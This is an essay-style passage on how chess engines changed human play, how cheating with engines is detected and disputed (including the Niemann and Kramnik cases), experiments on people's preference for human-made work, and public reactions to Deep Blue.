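Kasparov wrote in 2010 that engines had made players less dogmatic, because they now judged a move only by whether it worked, even if it looked wrong or broke a rule of thumb. AlphaZero later introduced a recognisable style. It often pushed the pawns at the edge of the board far forward, and it gave up material for advantages that might take 20 or 30 moves to matter. Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan analysed its games in *Game Changer* (2019), a book that many professionals read.

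Carlsen said in June 2019 that AlphaZero had made him "a very different player in terms of style". From July 2018 to October 2020 he went 125 slow games without a loss, winning 42 and drawing 83. In that time he sacrificed material for long-term pressure more readily than before. But when Bilalić and colleagues graded his moves with Stockfish, his best years by average error were around 2012 and 2013. He may have become harder for people to play against without choosing better moves by Stockfish's standards, a change that average error would not show.

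DeepMind researchers have also tried to teach AlphaZero's ideas directly. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, describe the method:

1. They searched AlphaZero's neural network for patterns of internal activity that went with particular plans. They called each pattern a concept.
2. They kept the concepts that contained something missing from human games and that helped another program learn to choose AlphaZero's moves.
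3. They picked positions that illustrated each concept and gave them to four top grandmasters as puzzles.
4. The grandmasters tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to others, and were then tested again.

In one position, most players would continue their kingside attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moved its queen to the back rank to regroup on the other side of the board, which it evaluated as the only way to keep an advantage.

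All four grandmasters found more of AlphaZero's moves after seeing its solutions. Four people are too few to establish how large the effect is or whether other players would share it, and the experiment had no comparison group studying ordinary puzzles. The grandmasters may have learned a specific idea, or just that the answer was probably a move they would normally dismiss. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the experiment can't show whether they would score better against people.

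### Memorised openings

A professional preparing for a game chooses an opening, has an engine analyse it for hours, and looks for a move the opponent probably hasn't studied. The player then memorises the best continuation against each likely reply. If the opponent enters the prepared line, the player can repeat moves that a superhuman engine has checked, while the opponent has to work out replies unaided and with limited time.

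Players also prepared openings before engines, but their analysis contained mistakes, and a good new idea might keep working for years. Now an opponent who faces a new idea can check it that evening with the same free engine the player used, and have a reply ready for the next game. Both sides have to learn more and more moves just to stay level, which rewards memory and leaves less time for other parts of the game.

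Preparation has also led players to choose inferior moves on purpose. A line that the engine rates slightly lower may work better in practice if the opponent is less likely to have memorised the replies. An engine used to grade games counts such a choice as an error. Some of the apparent decline in elite play around 2020 could therefore reflect sensible responses to opponents' preparation, though nobody seems to have tested this.

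### Draws at the top

In November 2018 Carlsen defended his title in London against the American Fabiano Caruana. All twelve slow games ended in draws, which had never happened in a world championship match. In the last one Carlsen had the better position and more time, but he offered a draw to reach the tie-break of faster games, which he won 3–0.

Many people blamed engines. The figures for other title matches make this less clear.

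| Title match | Slow games | Draws | Share drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpov–Kasparov, 1984–85 (abandoned) | 48 | 40 | 83% |
| Anand–Carlsen, 2013 | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| Carlsen–Anand, 2014 | 11 | 7 | 64% |
| Carlsen–Karjakin, 2016 | 12 | 10 | 83% |
| Carlsen–Caruana, 2018 | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| Carlsen–Nepomniachtchi, 2021 | 11 | 7 | 64% |
| Nepomniachtchi–Ding, 2023 | 14 | 8 | 57% |
| Ding–Gukesh, 2024 | 14 | 9 | 64% |

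Karpov and Kasparov drew 40 games in their 1984–85 match, before any engine could have helped either of them much. In the world championship matches from 2013 to 2024, 60 of the 84 slow games were drawn, or 71 per cent. If each game had independently had that chance of a draw, a match would open with twelve straight draws about once in 57 matches. The 2018 London match, in which all twelve slow games were drawn, was exceptional even for its time, and the next three matches had plenty of wins.

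Engines probably make draws easier to get, because a well-prepared player with Black can reach a safe position from memory. But people still lose games through errors under pressure, so draws are still less common in elite over-the-board chess than in the correspondence championship.

### Faster games and shuffled pieces

Organisers and players have responded in two main ways, one of which is to play faster. With less time, people defend worse and draw less, so rapid games now settle drawn title matches and fill much of the elite calendar. But players also have less time to find deep ideas of their own. Carlsen decided in 2022 not to defend his slow-chess title again, saying he lacked motivation for another match, but he kept competing for the rapid and blitz titles.

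The other response is Chess960, which Fischer introduced in 1996. The pawns start in their usual places, but a draw of lots decides the order of the pieces behind them, and both sides get the same order. Each side's two bishops must stand on squares of opposite colours, and the king must stand somewhere between the rooks. The number of possible starting positions follows from these rules:

- One bishop can go on any of four light squares and the other on any of four dark squares, which gives 16 arrangements.
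- The queen can go on any of the six squares left, which makes 96.
- The two knights can share the remaining five squares in ten ways, which makes 960.
- The rooks and king fill the last three squares, with the king in the middle.

Engines play Chess960 just as well as ordinary chess, so shuffling the back-rank pieces doesn't make people any more competitive with them. It does stop players from relying much on memorised engine analysis, because they usually learn the starting position only shortly before the game and nobody can memorise deep analysis of all 960.

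Carlsen and the German entrepreneur Jan Henric Buettner built a professional tour around Chess960 in 2025 under the name Freestyle Chess. Ordinary chess remains far more popular. Most amateurs forget their openings after a few moves, so they don't have the problem that Chess960 solves. A shuffled start also makes the openings they do know useless, and some of the 960 positions give White a larger advantage than the normal one does.

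## Cheating cases and the enforcement of human-only play

Outside correspondence chess, a player who consults an engine during a game is usually cheating. Phones make this tempting, since by 2009 a program running on one could already beat strong tournament players. Organisers have kept competition human by searching players, testing their moves statistically and banning those they catch. These measures cost money, reduce players' privacy and sometimes put honest players under suspicion.

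### Why one hint can decide a game

Masters find good moves in most positions without help. Their games often depend on one or two moments when a player overlooks a strong move or doesn't realise that the position calls for careful thought. A cheater needs an engine only at those moments, and it doesn't have to supply the move. If an accomplice signals that there is a win in the position, a grandmaster will often find it, just as people solve puzzles more easily than they spot the same ideas in a game. Carlsen said in 2021 that one or two hints of this kind would make him almost invincible.

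Suppose two players are equally strong, and an engine hint turns a draw into a win for one of them once every four games. That player's expected score rises from 50 to 62.5 per cent, equivalent to almost 90 rating points under the Elo formula. Yet the cheat has played perhaps only one engine move in those four games.

### The 2006 title match

In 2006 Kramnik and Topalov played a match in Elista, Russia, to unify two rival world titles. Topalov's manager, Silvio Danailov, complained that Kramnik was visiting his private bathroom suspiciously often. After officials locked the players' private bathrooms, Kramnik refused to play the fifth game and forfeited it. Danailov also published figures on how often Kramnik's moves matched those of the engine Fritz 9. Nobody found a device or any other proof of cheating, and Kramnik won the match on tie-breaks.

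In *Chess Research and Public Interests*, Regan (2026) traces his work on cheating to this dispute. He began by trying to reproduce the accusation, and noticed that an engine often changes its first choice as it searches deeper. The number of moves that match the engine's therefore depends on when the tester stops the search, and counting a match at any depth raises it. Many moves are also practically forced, because every alternative loses at once, so a strong player will match the engine on them anyway. A match rate means little without an estimate of the rate expected from an honest player in the same positions.

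### Testing a player's moves

The test that grew out of this work compares a player's moves with a prediction. In simplified form, it has four steps:

1. The tester leaves out memorised opening moves and has an engine evaluate the options in each remaining position.
2. A statistical model, fitted to many games by honest players, estimates the probability p that someone with this rating would choose the engine's first move. The wider the gap between the best move and the next best, the higher the probability.
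3. Adding up the probabilities gives the expected number of matches, E. The typical chance variation around it, called the standard deviation, is σ = √(sum of p × (1 − p)).
4. The tester counts the actual matches, M, and calculates z = (M − E)/σ. This z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the player exceeded the prediction.

Here is an example with invented numbers, for a player who made 200 relevant moves in a nine-game tournament.

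| Kind of position | Moves | Chance of a match on each | Expected matches | Sum of p × (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly forced move | 40 | 95% | 38 | 1.90 |
| One move clearly better | 100 | 60% | 60 | 24.00 |
| Several moves about equal | 60 | 35% | 21 | 13.65 |
| All positions | 200 | | 119 | 39.55 |

The standard deviation is the square root of 39.55, or about 6.3. If the player matched the engine 141 times, 22 more than expected, the z-score is about 3.5. An honest player would get a z-score that high by luck about once in 4,300 tournaments.

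This assumes the model is right. A child who is improving quickly may be much stronger than their rating, in which case the model predicts too few matches and z comes out too high. Moves in a game are also not fully independent, because one plan can determine several of them, so the real variation may be larger than the formula gives.

The test is also weak against careful cheats. Taking one engine move in each of the nine games would have added at most nine matches and raised the player's z by about 1.4. Roughly one honest player in thirteen scores 1.4 or higher by luck. A normal z-score is good evidence against heavy engine use but weak evidence against an occasional hint.

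### Screening thousands of players

When testers screen thousands of players, they can expect to see some results that would be remarkable in a test of one named player. Suppose they screen 10,000 players, of whom 20 are cheating. The table shows how many players they would flag at different thresholds, with invented figures for how many of the cheats each threshold catches.

| Threshold for z | Honest players flagged | Cheats flagged | Honest share of those flagged |
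|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 227 | 16 | 93% |
| 3 | 13 | 12 | 53% |
| 3.5 | 2.3 | 10 | 19% |
| 4.5 | 0.03 | 6 | under 1% |

At a threshold of 3.5, almost a fifth of the flagged players are innocent, even though each honest player has only a one in 4,300 chance of being flagged. A stricter threshold flags fewer honest players but misses most of the cheaters.

The same score makes cheating much more likely if there was already a reason to suspect the player. Suppose officials find a phone near the board and put the chance of cheating at one in ten before anyone checks the moves. If half of all cheats score at least 3.5, a player with such a score is innocent in only about one in 240 cases. Statistics are therefore most useful for deciding whom to watch, or for supporting other evidence.

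Chess.com's *Fair Play Team Estimates Cheating Rate In Titled Tuesday* examined the site's weekly blitz event for titled players and identified 674 players who did better than a model predicted at least once in a year. Chess.com eventually closed the accounts of 3.6 per cent of them for cheating in the event, compared with 0.7 per cent of the 3,666 players who never overperformed. Overperformers were about five times as likely to lose their accounts, but more than 96 per cent kept them. There were about 24 closures among the overperformers and 26 among the rest, so a search limited to surprising results would have missed about half of the players the site caught.

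### Searches and closed accounts

The simplest defence at tournaments is to keep devices away from players. Under FIDE's rules, a player who has an unapproved phone in the playing venue normally loses the game. Arbiters, the referees of chess, may search bags and clothing, and major events use metal detectors. Some organisers delay the broadcast of moves by about 15 minutes so that an accomplice outside the hall can't follow the game live and send advice. Small weekend tournaments can rarely afford much of this and depend more on trust.

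Chess websites can't search every online player's home, so they mostly look for evidence of cheating in the games. In early 2025 Chess.com analysed about 20 million games a day, according to *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com*. From January to March of that year it closed about 314,000 accounts for breaking its fair-play rules. Of these, 34 belonged to titled players, including three grandmasters.

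The numbers have since risen. Chess.com closed 152,000 accounts in January 2026, from more than 1.2 million reports, according to its *Fair Play Update* (2026). It says it closed 0.52 per cent of active users for cheating that month, or about one in 200. The share was 0.3 per cent in mid-2025, according to TarjeiJS's *100,000 Accounts Closed Per Month As Chess.com Eyes New Anti-Cheating Measures*. The increase could mean more cheating or better detection. In March 2026 the site closed 130,000 accounts, 18 of them belonging to titled players, according to that month's *Fair Play Update* (2026).

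TarjeiJS puts the fair-play team at 30 people. The 130,000 account closures a month come to more than 4,000 per person, so most of the work must be automated. The company decides on closures itself, without an independent hearing, and some are presumably mistaken. Because a cheat can open several accounts, the number of closures may also exceed the number of cheats.

Chess.com is stricter when money is involved. It used to handle most closures of titled players' accounts privately. In July 2024, it announced in *Fair Play Titled Player Closure Process* that it would publicly mark the accounts of titled players who cheated in prize events, or who cheated again in casual games after a second chance. Since September 2025, it has required everyone in its prize events to run Proctor, a monitoring program, and it says engine cheating in those events has fallen significantly.

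### A proven case

In October 2024, officials at the Spanish team championship expelled Kirill Shevchenko, a grandmaster playing for Romania, after a phone was found in a toilet cubicle at the venue. He denied cheating. FIDE's disciplinary commission found him guilty, and its appeal chamber unanimously upheld the finding. He received a three-year ban with one year suspended, according to FIDE.

The case began with physical evidence and went through two hearings, where the player could answer the charge. Few accusations get that far, because when no device is found, the only evidence may be a pattern of moves.

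### Carlsen and Niemann

In September 2022 Carlsen lost to Hans Niemann, a 19-year-old American grandmaster, at the Sinquefield Cup in St. Louis. Carlsen withdrew from the tournament the next day without giving a reason, and many people took this as an accusation of cheating. Later that month he said openly that he believed Niemann had cheated more, and more recently, than Niemann had admitted.

Niemann had admitted cheating in online games when he was 12 and 16, but denied ever cheating over the board. In October, Chess.com alleged that he had probably cheated in more than 100 online games, some of them for prize money (Front Office Sports, *Report Alleges Chess Grandmaster Cheated in Over 100 Games*). Chess.com was not neutral, since it was buying Carlsen's business, Play Magnus. Chess.com's report found no direct evidence that Niemann had cheated against Carlsen in St. Louis. Regan tested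 Niemann's over-the-board games and found no sign of cheating, though his method could easily miss cheating that involved only a few hints.

Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com and others for at least $100 million. A federal judge dismissed the case in June 2023, and the parties settled that August. Chess.com let Niemann play on the site again, and Carlsen acknowledged that there was no determinative evidence of cheating in their game and agreed to play him in future. The settlement did not establish whether the allegations about online games were true. FIDE later fined Carlsen €10,000 for withdrawing without a valid reason, but cleared him of making a reckless accusation.

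Publicly, therefore, there is some admitted cheating online, a disputed allegation of much more, and no proof of cheating over the board. The world's best player had nevertheless left a major tournament because he didn't trust his opponent's moves.

### Kramnik's accusations

Kramnik, the target of the 2006 allegations, later became chess's most prominent accuser. From 2023 he published statistics about named players' online results, and he often called Titled Tuesday "Cheating Tuesday". He said he was asking for investigations, not accusing anyone. The players he singled out included Nakamura, the Czech grandmaster David Navara and Daniel Naroditsky, an American grandmaster and popular commentator who died in October 2025, aged 29.

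Long winning streaks were one source of suspicion. Nakamura, for example, had scored 45 wins and a draw in 46 online games. A player who wins 92 per cent of games against weaker opponents has about a 2.3 per cent chance of winning any particular 45 in a row, but over 5,000 games should have about nine separate streaks at least that long. Anyone who calculates the probability of a streak after noticing it has to allow for all the other games in which one could have occurred.

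FIDE's experts reached a similar conclusion about the actual games. Smerdon, the grandmaster who beat Komodo at knight odds, applied Kramnik's own parameters to Chess.com's top 50 blitz players and found their streaks consistent with normal variation. Regan found no evidence of cheating in Nakamura's or Naroditsky's Titled Tuesday games. Kramnik replied that the experts were biased and had misrepresented his method, which looked for "overperforming streaks", not just wins.

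In July 2026 the FIDE Ethics & Disciplinary Commission unanimously found Kramnik guilty of bullying and of failing in his duty as a role model (*Case no. 12/2025*, 2026). By two votes to one, it also found that he had made reckless accusations of cheating. It banned him for two years, with the second year suspended, and ordered him to do twelve months of unpaid service to chess. The commission did not decide whether his method for detecting cheating worked, because he had not fully disclosed it. It objected to his publishing suspicions about named people instead of using FIDE's confidential procedures.

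The chairman, Khaled Arfa, dissented on the charge of reckless accusation. He argued that publishing statistics is not in itself an accusation, and that Kramnik had reasonable grounds for suspicion because other leading players had also complained about cheating online. The majority replied that general worries about online cheating don't justify accusing particular people.

Navara told FIDE that the suspicion had caused panic attacks and suicidal thoughts. Friends of Naroditsky described severe distress, but the investigators' report did not claim that the accusations caused his death, and Kramnik denies any link. World Chess quotes Kramnik as saying FIDE was punishing him for "raising legitimate concerns". He appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which set a hearing for 4 December 2026, and is separately suing FIDE for about $675,000, according to РИА Новости's *Стала известна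 дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE* (2026).

### What a title depends on

A chess title would mean little if anyone could win one with a hidden phone. Enforcement doesn't have to catch every cheat, but players need good reason to think that most results are honest. Even unproven cheating can lower the value of winning an event. According to Arfa's dissent, Caruana, Carlsen's challenger in 2018, had publicly said he lacked respect for Titled Tuesday because of unchecked cheating.

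Correspondence players work from home for months, so organisers could hardly enforce a ban on engines. Correspondence chess survives without a ban, although results at the top level no longer separate the players. Casual online chess has also survived, even though players can't be sure that their opponents are playing unaided. People can enjoy chess when engines are allowed or suspected, but rankings keep their value only where others can verify that the moves were human.

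## Why human performance keeps its value, from experiments and testimony

Rules against engines keep a competition human, but they don't explain why people want that. The four common explanations lead to different predictions about how people will play, watch and pay. Experiments on art, music and writing test one of them directly by changing what people believe about who made a work.

### What each explanation predicts

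The simplest explanation is that people enjoy playing chess. If so, they should keep playing when nobody is watching and nothing is at stake, and they should stop if the game becomes less fun, even if its titles keep their prestige. The millions of casual games played online every day fit this explanation. So does the popularity of weakened bots, because someone who only wants an enjoyable game doesn't need a human opponent.

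*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) remarks, though, that playing against engines became "less fun and less instructive" as they overtook the best players. Limiting how far an engine looks ahead makes it easier to beat, but it won't necessarily choose the moves that a person of the same strength would.

People may also play chess to get better at it. These players would probably compare themselves mainly with their own past results and welcome engines as trainers. A stronger machine probably wouldn't discourage them, because it doesn't undo their progress. The huge supply of online puzzles suggests some demand for such practice. But most players seem to use engine analysis sparingly, which is surprising if improvement is their main aim.

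Spectators may be interested in the players' effort and life stories. If so, they should prefer games between people to better games between engines, and think less of a performance when they learn that a machine produced it. Chess.com promotes its human events far more than its engine championship, presumably because more people watch the human events.

The remaining explanation is that people value rank itself, which economists would call a positional good.

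### Rank as a positional good

The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). An economy can usually make more cars or more food, but it can't give everyone a leading job or a secluded house in beautiful countryside. Such things are scarce by nature, or lose their appeal when many people have them. Hirsch thought that people would compete harder for them as societies became richer, often with no overall gain. He compared this to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better.

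The world chess title is an almost purely positional good, since only one person can hold it however well everyone plays. Ratings are positional too, and an engine that stays out of human tournaments affects neither. Its strength therefore need not reduce the value of a human title.

If rank is what people value, they should work hard to keep engines out of competition. A title should also lose its appeal if engine help can win it or if results stop separating the players. Tournament searches and bans fit the first prediction. The correspondence championship fits the second, since nearly every game is drawn and the federation couldn't find enough willing finalists, though the shortage may have other causes.

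Ranking high among humans isn't enough for everyone. The Go champion Lee Sedol retired partly because AI had become unbeatable. Hirsch's idea also doesn't explain why people compete at chess in particular. A title matters little unless other people care who holds it, and they probably care only if they enjoy the game or follow the players.

### Changing only the label

In a label experiment, researchers show participants the same work and tell some, chosen at random, that a person made it and the others that AI did. Any average difference between the two groups' judgments, beyond chance, comes from the label.

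*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans, reports the largest set of these experiments, 16 on creative writing with 27,491 participants. The researchers had ChatGPT write poems and stories, then varied whether readers believed AI had written them. The AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2 per cent, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. Making the AI seem more human, or describing the work as a collaboration with a person, didn't reliably reduce the penalty.

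The results varied between experiments, so a single one is a poor guide. The study's *Online Appendix* describes an experiment with 2,753 readers in which the AI label clearly lowered ratings of creativity, quality and enjoyment. In another, with 2,755 readers, only enjoyment clearly fell. The label lowered ratings less for stories about aliens than for stories about people, at least on creativity and enjoyment. Earlier, *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023) had found no meaningful effect for short stories but a penalty for emotional first-person poems.

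Studies of other kinds of work find gaps of about the same size. *Where does the bias begin?* tested labels on pictures, and *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) compared music with a soundtrack label, an AI label or no label. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) had 254 people each read one of two very short stories, both by the AI model Claude. The table gives the average ratings.

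| Study | Human or soundtrack label | AI label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Where does the bias begin?* (pictures) | 5.29 | 5.03 | −5% |
| *Perception of AI-Generated Music* | 3.15 | 2.87 | −9% |
| Todasco and Cesare (stories) | 4.72 | 4.52 | −4% |

The rating scales differ, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Todasco and Cesare's gap could easily be due to chance, and they conclude that the label had no reliable effect. But their experiment was too small to detect a 6 per cent penalty reliably, so it doesn't contradict the larger project.

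In the music study, labeling music as human work seems to have raised ratings more than labeling it as AI work lowered them. Unlabeled music scored 2.89, almost the same as music with the AI label. However, "soundtrack" suggests a professional production as well as a human composer, so some of the increase may have had nothing to do with AI.

Helping people interpret a work can also shrink the gap. In *Where does the bias begin?*, viewers who had no cues to a picture's meaning rated it 0.40 points lower when it had an AI label. For viewers who had such cues, the averages imply a gap of about 0.12 points.

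AI models have a similar bias. Haverals (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, measured how authorship labels changed judgements of literary style. People favoured writing labelled as human by 13.7 percentage points, and AI models favoured it by 34.3. Haverals suggests that the models absorbed people's attitudes during training.

### Effort, or the appearance of it

Labels had a much larger effect on how much work people thought a story took. Todasco and Cesare's readers typically guessed that a story took 148 minutes to write if it carried a human name and 6 minutes if it carried Claude's. Readers who guessed longer times also tended to enjoy the story more (correlation 0.29). In two of the experiments in the *Online Appendix*, the AI label no longer lowered ratings once the researchers adjusted for perceived effort.

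These results support the idea that people value effort, but they can't show whether people judge the effort behind a work before they judge its quality. A reader may enjoy a story first and then conclude that someone worked hard on it.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, found a related pattern in a test that a popular blog ran in 2024. More than 11,000 people looked at 50 unlabelled pictures, 26 of them by AI, judged which ones humans had made and named a favourite. The median score was only 60 per cent correct.

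Respondents judged their own favourite picture to be human-made 76.6 per cent of the time, while other respondents judged the same pictures to be human-made 54.6 per cent of the time. Respondents who liked a picture were more likely to think a person had made it, and this held for every picture, including those made by AI. Among the respondents with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47 per cent still chose an AI picture as their favourite.

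People can act on a preference for human work only if they know who made what. This is easier to know at a chess tournament, where spectators can watch the players make their moves, and arbiters search for hidden devices.

### From ratings to purchases

Sultana, Islam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 70 people, most of them students, for *Struggle Premium*, and 72.9 per cent said they would pay more for something a person had made.

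The question didn't include a price or a better AI version as an alternative, and some respondents may have wanted to seem supportive of artists. A stated preference like this can't show how much people would pay, or whether they would pay extra at all when they had to choose.

In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) had 654 Americans read the beginning of a story written by GPT-4. Half believed that the author Jason Brown had written it, and the other half knew that it came from ChatGPT. The researchers then asked each reader how much of a real 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes of typing they would do for it.

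A random draw set the price. Readers whose stated limit was at least that high got the ending and paid the price drawn. They had good reason to state their true limit, because a higher one could make them overpay and a lower one could make them miss the ending.

The AI label lowered readers' assessment of the story by 0.28 standard deviations, a modest but clear effect. Yet both groups offered about 18 cents on average, differing by only 0.2 cents, and about the same amount of work. More than a third of the readers said they would pay more for human writing, but the label made no clear difference to what those readers offered either.

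The readers made these offers in private, after they had started the story. The label might matter more to people choosing which book to buy, or to people who want to be seen supporting a human author.

Abel and Johnson kept the text the same, so the AI version was neither better nor cheaper. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, instead compared products that differed. In three studies with 1,025 participants, people designed small computer games by instructing an AI coding agent, while an AI designed other games on its own. Participants then tried the games and stated how much they would pay to play them for at least another minute, again with real payments.

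Buyers in the first study offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for people's games. The AI's games also did better than those designed by creative professionals. Amateurs had expected to beat the AI by 9 cents, and professionals by 17 cents. Buyers who weren't told who had designed a game couldn't distinguish the AI's work from a person's. They gave the AI's games a 59 per cent chance of being a person's work and people's games a 58 per cent chance.

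Across the studies, the AI's lead was 6.8 cents when buyers didn't know the designer and 6.0 cents when they did. The difference suggests a premium of 0.8 cents for human design, which could easily be due to chance. But the reported p-value implies a margin of error of about 6 cents either way, so the premium could be almost as large as the AI's lead in quality.

The researchers didn't sell the AI's games at a discount, but it is easy to work out what a discount would do. Suppose a buyer thinks the AI version's quality is worth q more, the AI version costs d less, and the buyer would pay a premium e simply because a person made the other one. The buyer chooses the human version only if

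e > q + d

With e at 0.8 cents and q at 6.8, the human version loses even at equal prices, and any discount on the AI version widens the gap.

These results apply less well to chess. An AI wrote the code for all the games, so buyers were never choosing fully human work. Buyers also wanted a good game to play, whereas people who watch a title match want to find out which of two people will win. They can't find that out from an engine match, no matter how cheap it is or how well the engines play.

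*Mixture of Masters* (2026), a paper on programs that imitate famous players, includes a more relevant survey. Everyone surveyed agreed that surprise and variety still matter in chess between people, but this is an opinion about play and doesn't show what audiences want. A better test would be to show fans the same game, tell some it was between two grandmasters and others it was between two engines, and compare how much each group would pay to watch the finish.

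### Whether chess is still as much fun

Stafford, a cognitive scientist, argues that "sheer performance is not what gives something meaning". People like playing chess, admire the effort champions put in and want to develop their own skill, and he thinks better machines don't change any of this. He compares chess to live music, which people still pay to hear although they have limitless recordings.

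The journalist Francisco Toro was also optimistic. In *Our Deep Blue Moment*, dated 14 April 2023 on Upcarta, he wrote that chess might be the best guide to life with intelligent machines. The following week, Persuasion published a reply, *Our Deep Blue Obsolescence*, by Sam Kahn, an editor at the magazine.

Kahn's favorite part of tournaments in the 1990s and 2000s was the argument after each game, when the players discussed what they should have done and onlookers of every standard suggested moves. When he returned to tournaments years later, he played a hard-fought draw. While he and his opponent queued for a sandwich afterward, his opponent entered the moves into an engine, which found so many blunders that both men felt sick. Kahn concludes that "the fun has gone out of it" and expects the same to happen in the arts.

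Kahn agrees with Stafford that performance isn't the point of playing. He says he plays because he enjoys it and hopes to do a little better than last time. But Stafford infers from chess's popularity that people still enjoy it, while Kahn describes a particular source of enjoyment that engines spoiled.

One reader replied that fish-finding sonar hasn't ruined fishing for people who just like being on the water, and advised Kahn to find opponents who feel the same about chess. This would work for a solitary hobby, but an argument after a game needs at least two people. It ends when anyone checks the answer on a phone, and Kahn can't stop his opponent from doing that even if he doesn't check himself.

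Judit Polgar and Ernő Rubik, who invented the Rubik's Cube, raise a similar concern in *How can humans prosper in the AI era?*, their September 2026 essay for *The Telegraph*. According to ChessBase's summary, they argue that solving a problem involves thinking, experimenting, failing and discovering, and that this experience matters more than efficiency. They think people may lose it as AI gets better at supplying answers.

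The rules of chess protect that experience during a game by banning outside help. Kahn noticed the change after the game, when players can look up the answer. An engine doesn't have to end the discussion, since it shows which move was best but not why. Two players could argue before checking the engine, but that takes some restraint when the answer is free and takes seconds to find.

The growth of chess doesn't necessarily count against Kahn, because people can play more often while enjoying each session less. *Why chess still fascinates us* (García, 2026) cites the number of Chess.com accounts as a sign of new life in the game, but the internet also made chess much cheaper and easier to play. People decide whether to play by weighing their enjoyment against the money, time and effort involved. Suppose someone rates an evening at a club at 6 for enjoyment and subtracts 5 for travel, fees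 and time, leaving a net benefit of 1. If they rate playing online at only 3 but subtract just 1, the net benefit is 2. That person may well play more often online, even though they enjoy each session half as much.

The people playing have also changed. Someone who took up chess in 2020 may never have had the kind of argument Kahn misses, and players who stopped enjoying tournaments may have left.

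Kahn's own evidence comes from one sandwich queue and his memories of being younger. He may be right about tournament players but wrong about the much larger number of casual online players, most of whom seem not to check their games with an engine. A chess club could easily test his complaint by asking a random half of its members each week to leave their phones alone for half an hour after a game, then asking everyone how much they had enjoyed the evening.

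## How press, experts and the public reinterpreted the milestone

For decades, leading AI researchers assumed that a machine good enough to beat the world chess champion would have to think. After Deep Blue won, many people said that chess didn't require much thought after all. The usual explanation, that they changed their standards to avoid calling a machine intelligent, is only partly right. Some of the best-known reactions date from before Kasparov lost.

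### Forecasts before 1997

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two American founders of AI research, made the most famous forecast in a 1957 lecture, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes at length. They predicted that four things would happen within ten years:

- A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
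- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements.

The chess prediction took forty years to come true. Just after Kasparov won the first match in February 1996, Simon explained why in a New York Times report, which The Spokesman-Review reprinted as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. He had expected programs to succeed by being selective, as grandmasters are, and had not understood that they would catch up through brute force.

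Simon was less apologetic in 1998, when he called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again (email exchange, Rapaport and Simon, 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). That assessment is generous. He was right that a computer would beat the champion, but his date was thirty years too early and he was wrong about the method, which mattered most to someone who studied how people think.

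The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the opposite mistake. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might answer an invitation to play with "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry."

The computer scientist Ernest Davis recalls finding this far-fetched even in 1979. Writing after the 1996 match, Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, calls it "thoroughly disproved". Deep Blue couldn't even answer the question of whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one. (It won't, because bishops move diagonally.)

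By February 1996, Hofstadter had lowered his opinion of chess. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he told the New York Times. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, because a machine can bypass deep thinking in chess just as people can fly without flapping wings.

Ensmenger's history of computer chess, *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011), presents this remark as a response to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov. But Hofstadter made it fifteen months earlier, when the machine had won one game and lost the match.

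Some experts underestimated chess computers. The AI researcher Drew McDermott told his students after the 1996 match that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. He admitted the mistake in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997), three days after Kasparov's defeat.

### From page A32 to the front page

When Deep Blue first beat Kasparov in a game, in February 1996, The New York Times put the story on page A32. Time's *kasparov deep blue funk* expressed mock horror at that placement and called the event "species-defining". In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, Kasparov describes a pawn sacrifice by the machine in that game as his first glimpse of artificial intelligence. After he came back to win the match, most commentators were relieved, though with some underlying unease, according to Science Musings (1996).

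The rematch got far more attention. *How Kasparov lost* (Keene, 1997) reports that the result took up almost the whole front page of the Independent, a British daily, and that the Sunday Times had run three articles on the match the day before.

*Newsweek*'s cover line, "The Brain's Last Stand", is now the best-known example of the coverage. Kasparov and Ensmenger both cite it as a response to Kasparov's defeat. But the issue is dated 5 May, six days before the match ended, so the cover promoted the match before anyone knew the result.

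Weber (1997) reported in the New York Times article *IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ* that the computer had "unseated humanity, at least temporarily", but he spent most of the article on Kasparov's collapse in the last game. Not all the experts he quoted were impressed. Lev Alburt, a former United States champion, had said that 100 grandmasters could beat Deep Blue and offered to bet $10,000 on one from outside the world's top 50.

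Other journalists mocked the drama almost at once. ABC News had called Deep Blue's win a "blue day for humankind". The Los Angeles Business Journal's *Computer Column* replied that the match was a "non-event", no more surprising than a motorcycle beating a bicycle or a steam shovel outdigging a man. When the chess teacher Bruce Pandolfini said that man might no longer be "the king of his universe", a columnist for Westword, a Denver weekly, told readers to calm down. Tucker wrote that "Deep Blue's victory is not our defeat" in *computer chess is just not real*, published in the Harvard student newspaper.

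So the indifference people now remember as society's eventual response was there from the start, alongside the alarm. These articles can't show which reaction was more common among the public, because editors choose stories they think will interest readers, and a columnist can mock a panic by quoting only a few alarmed people.

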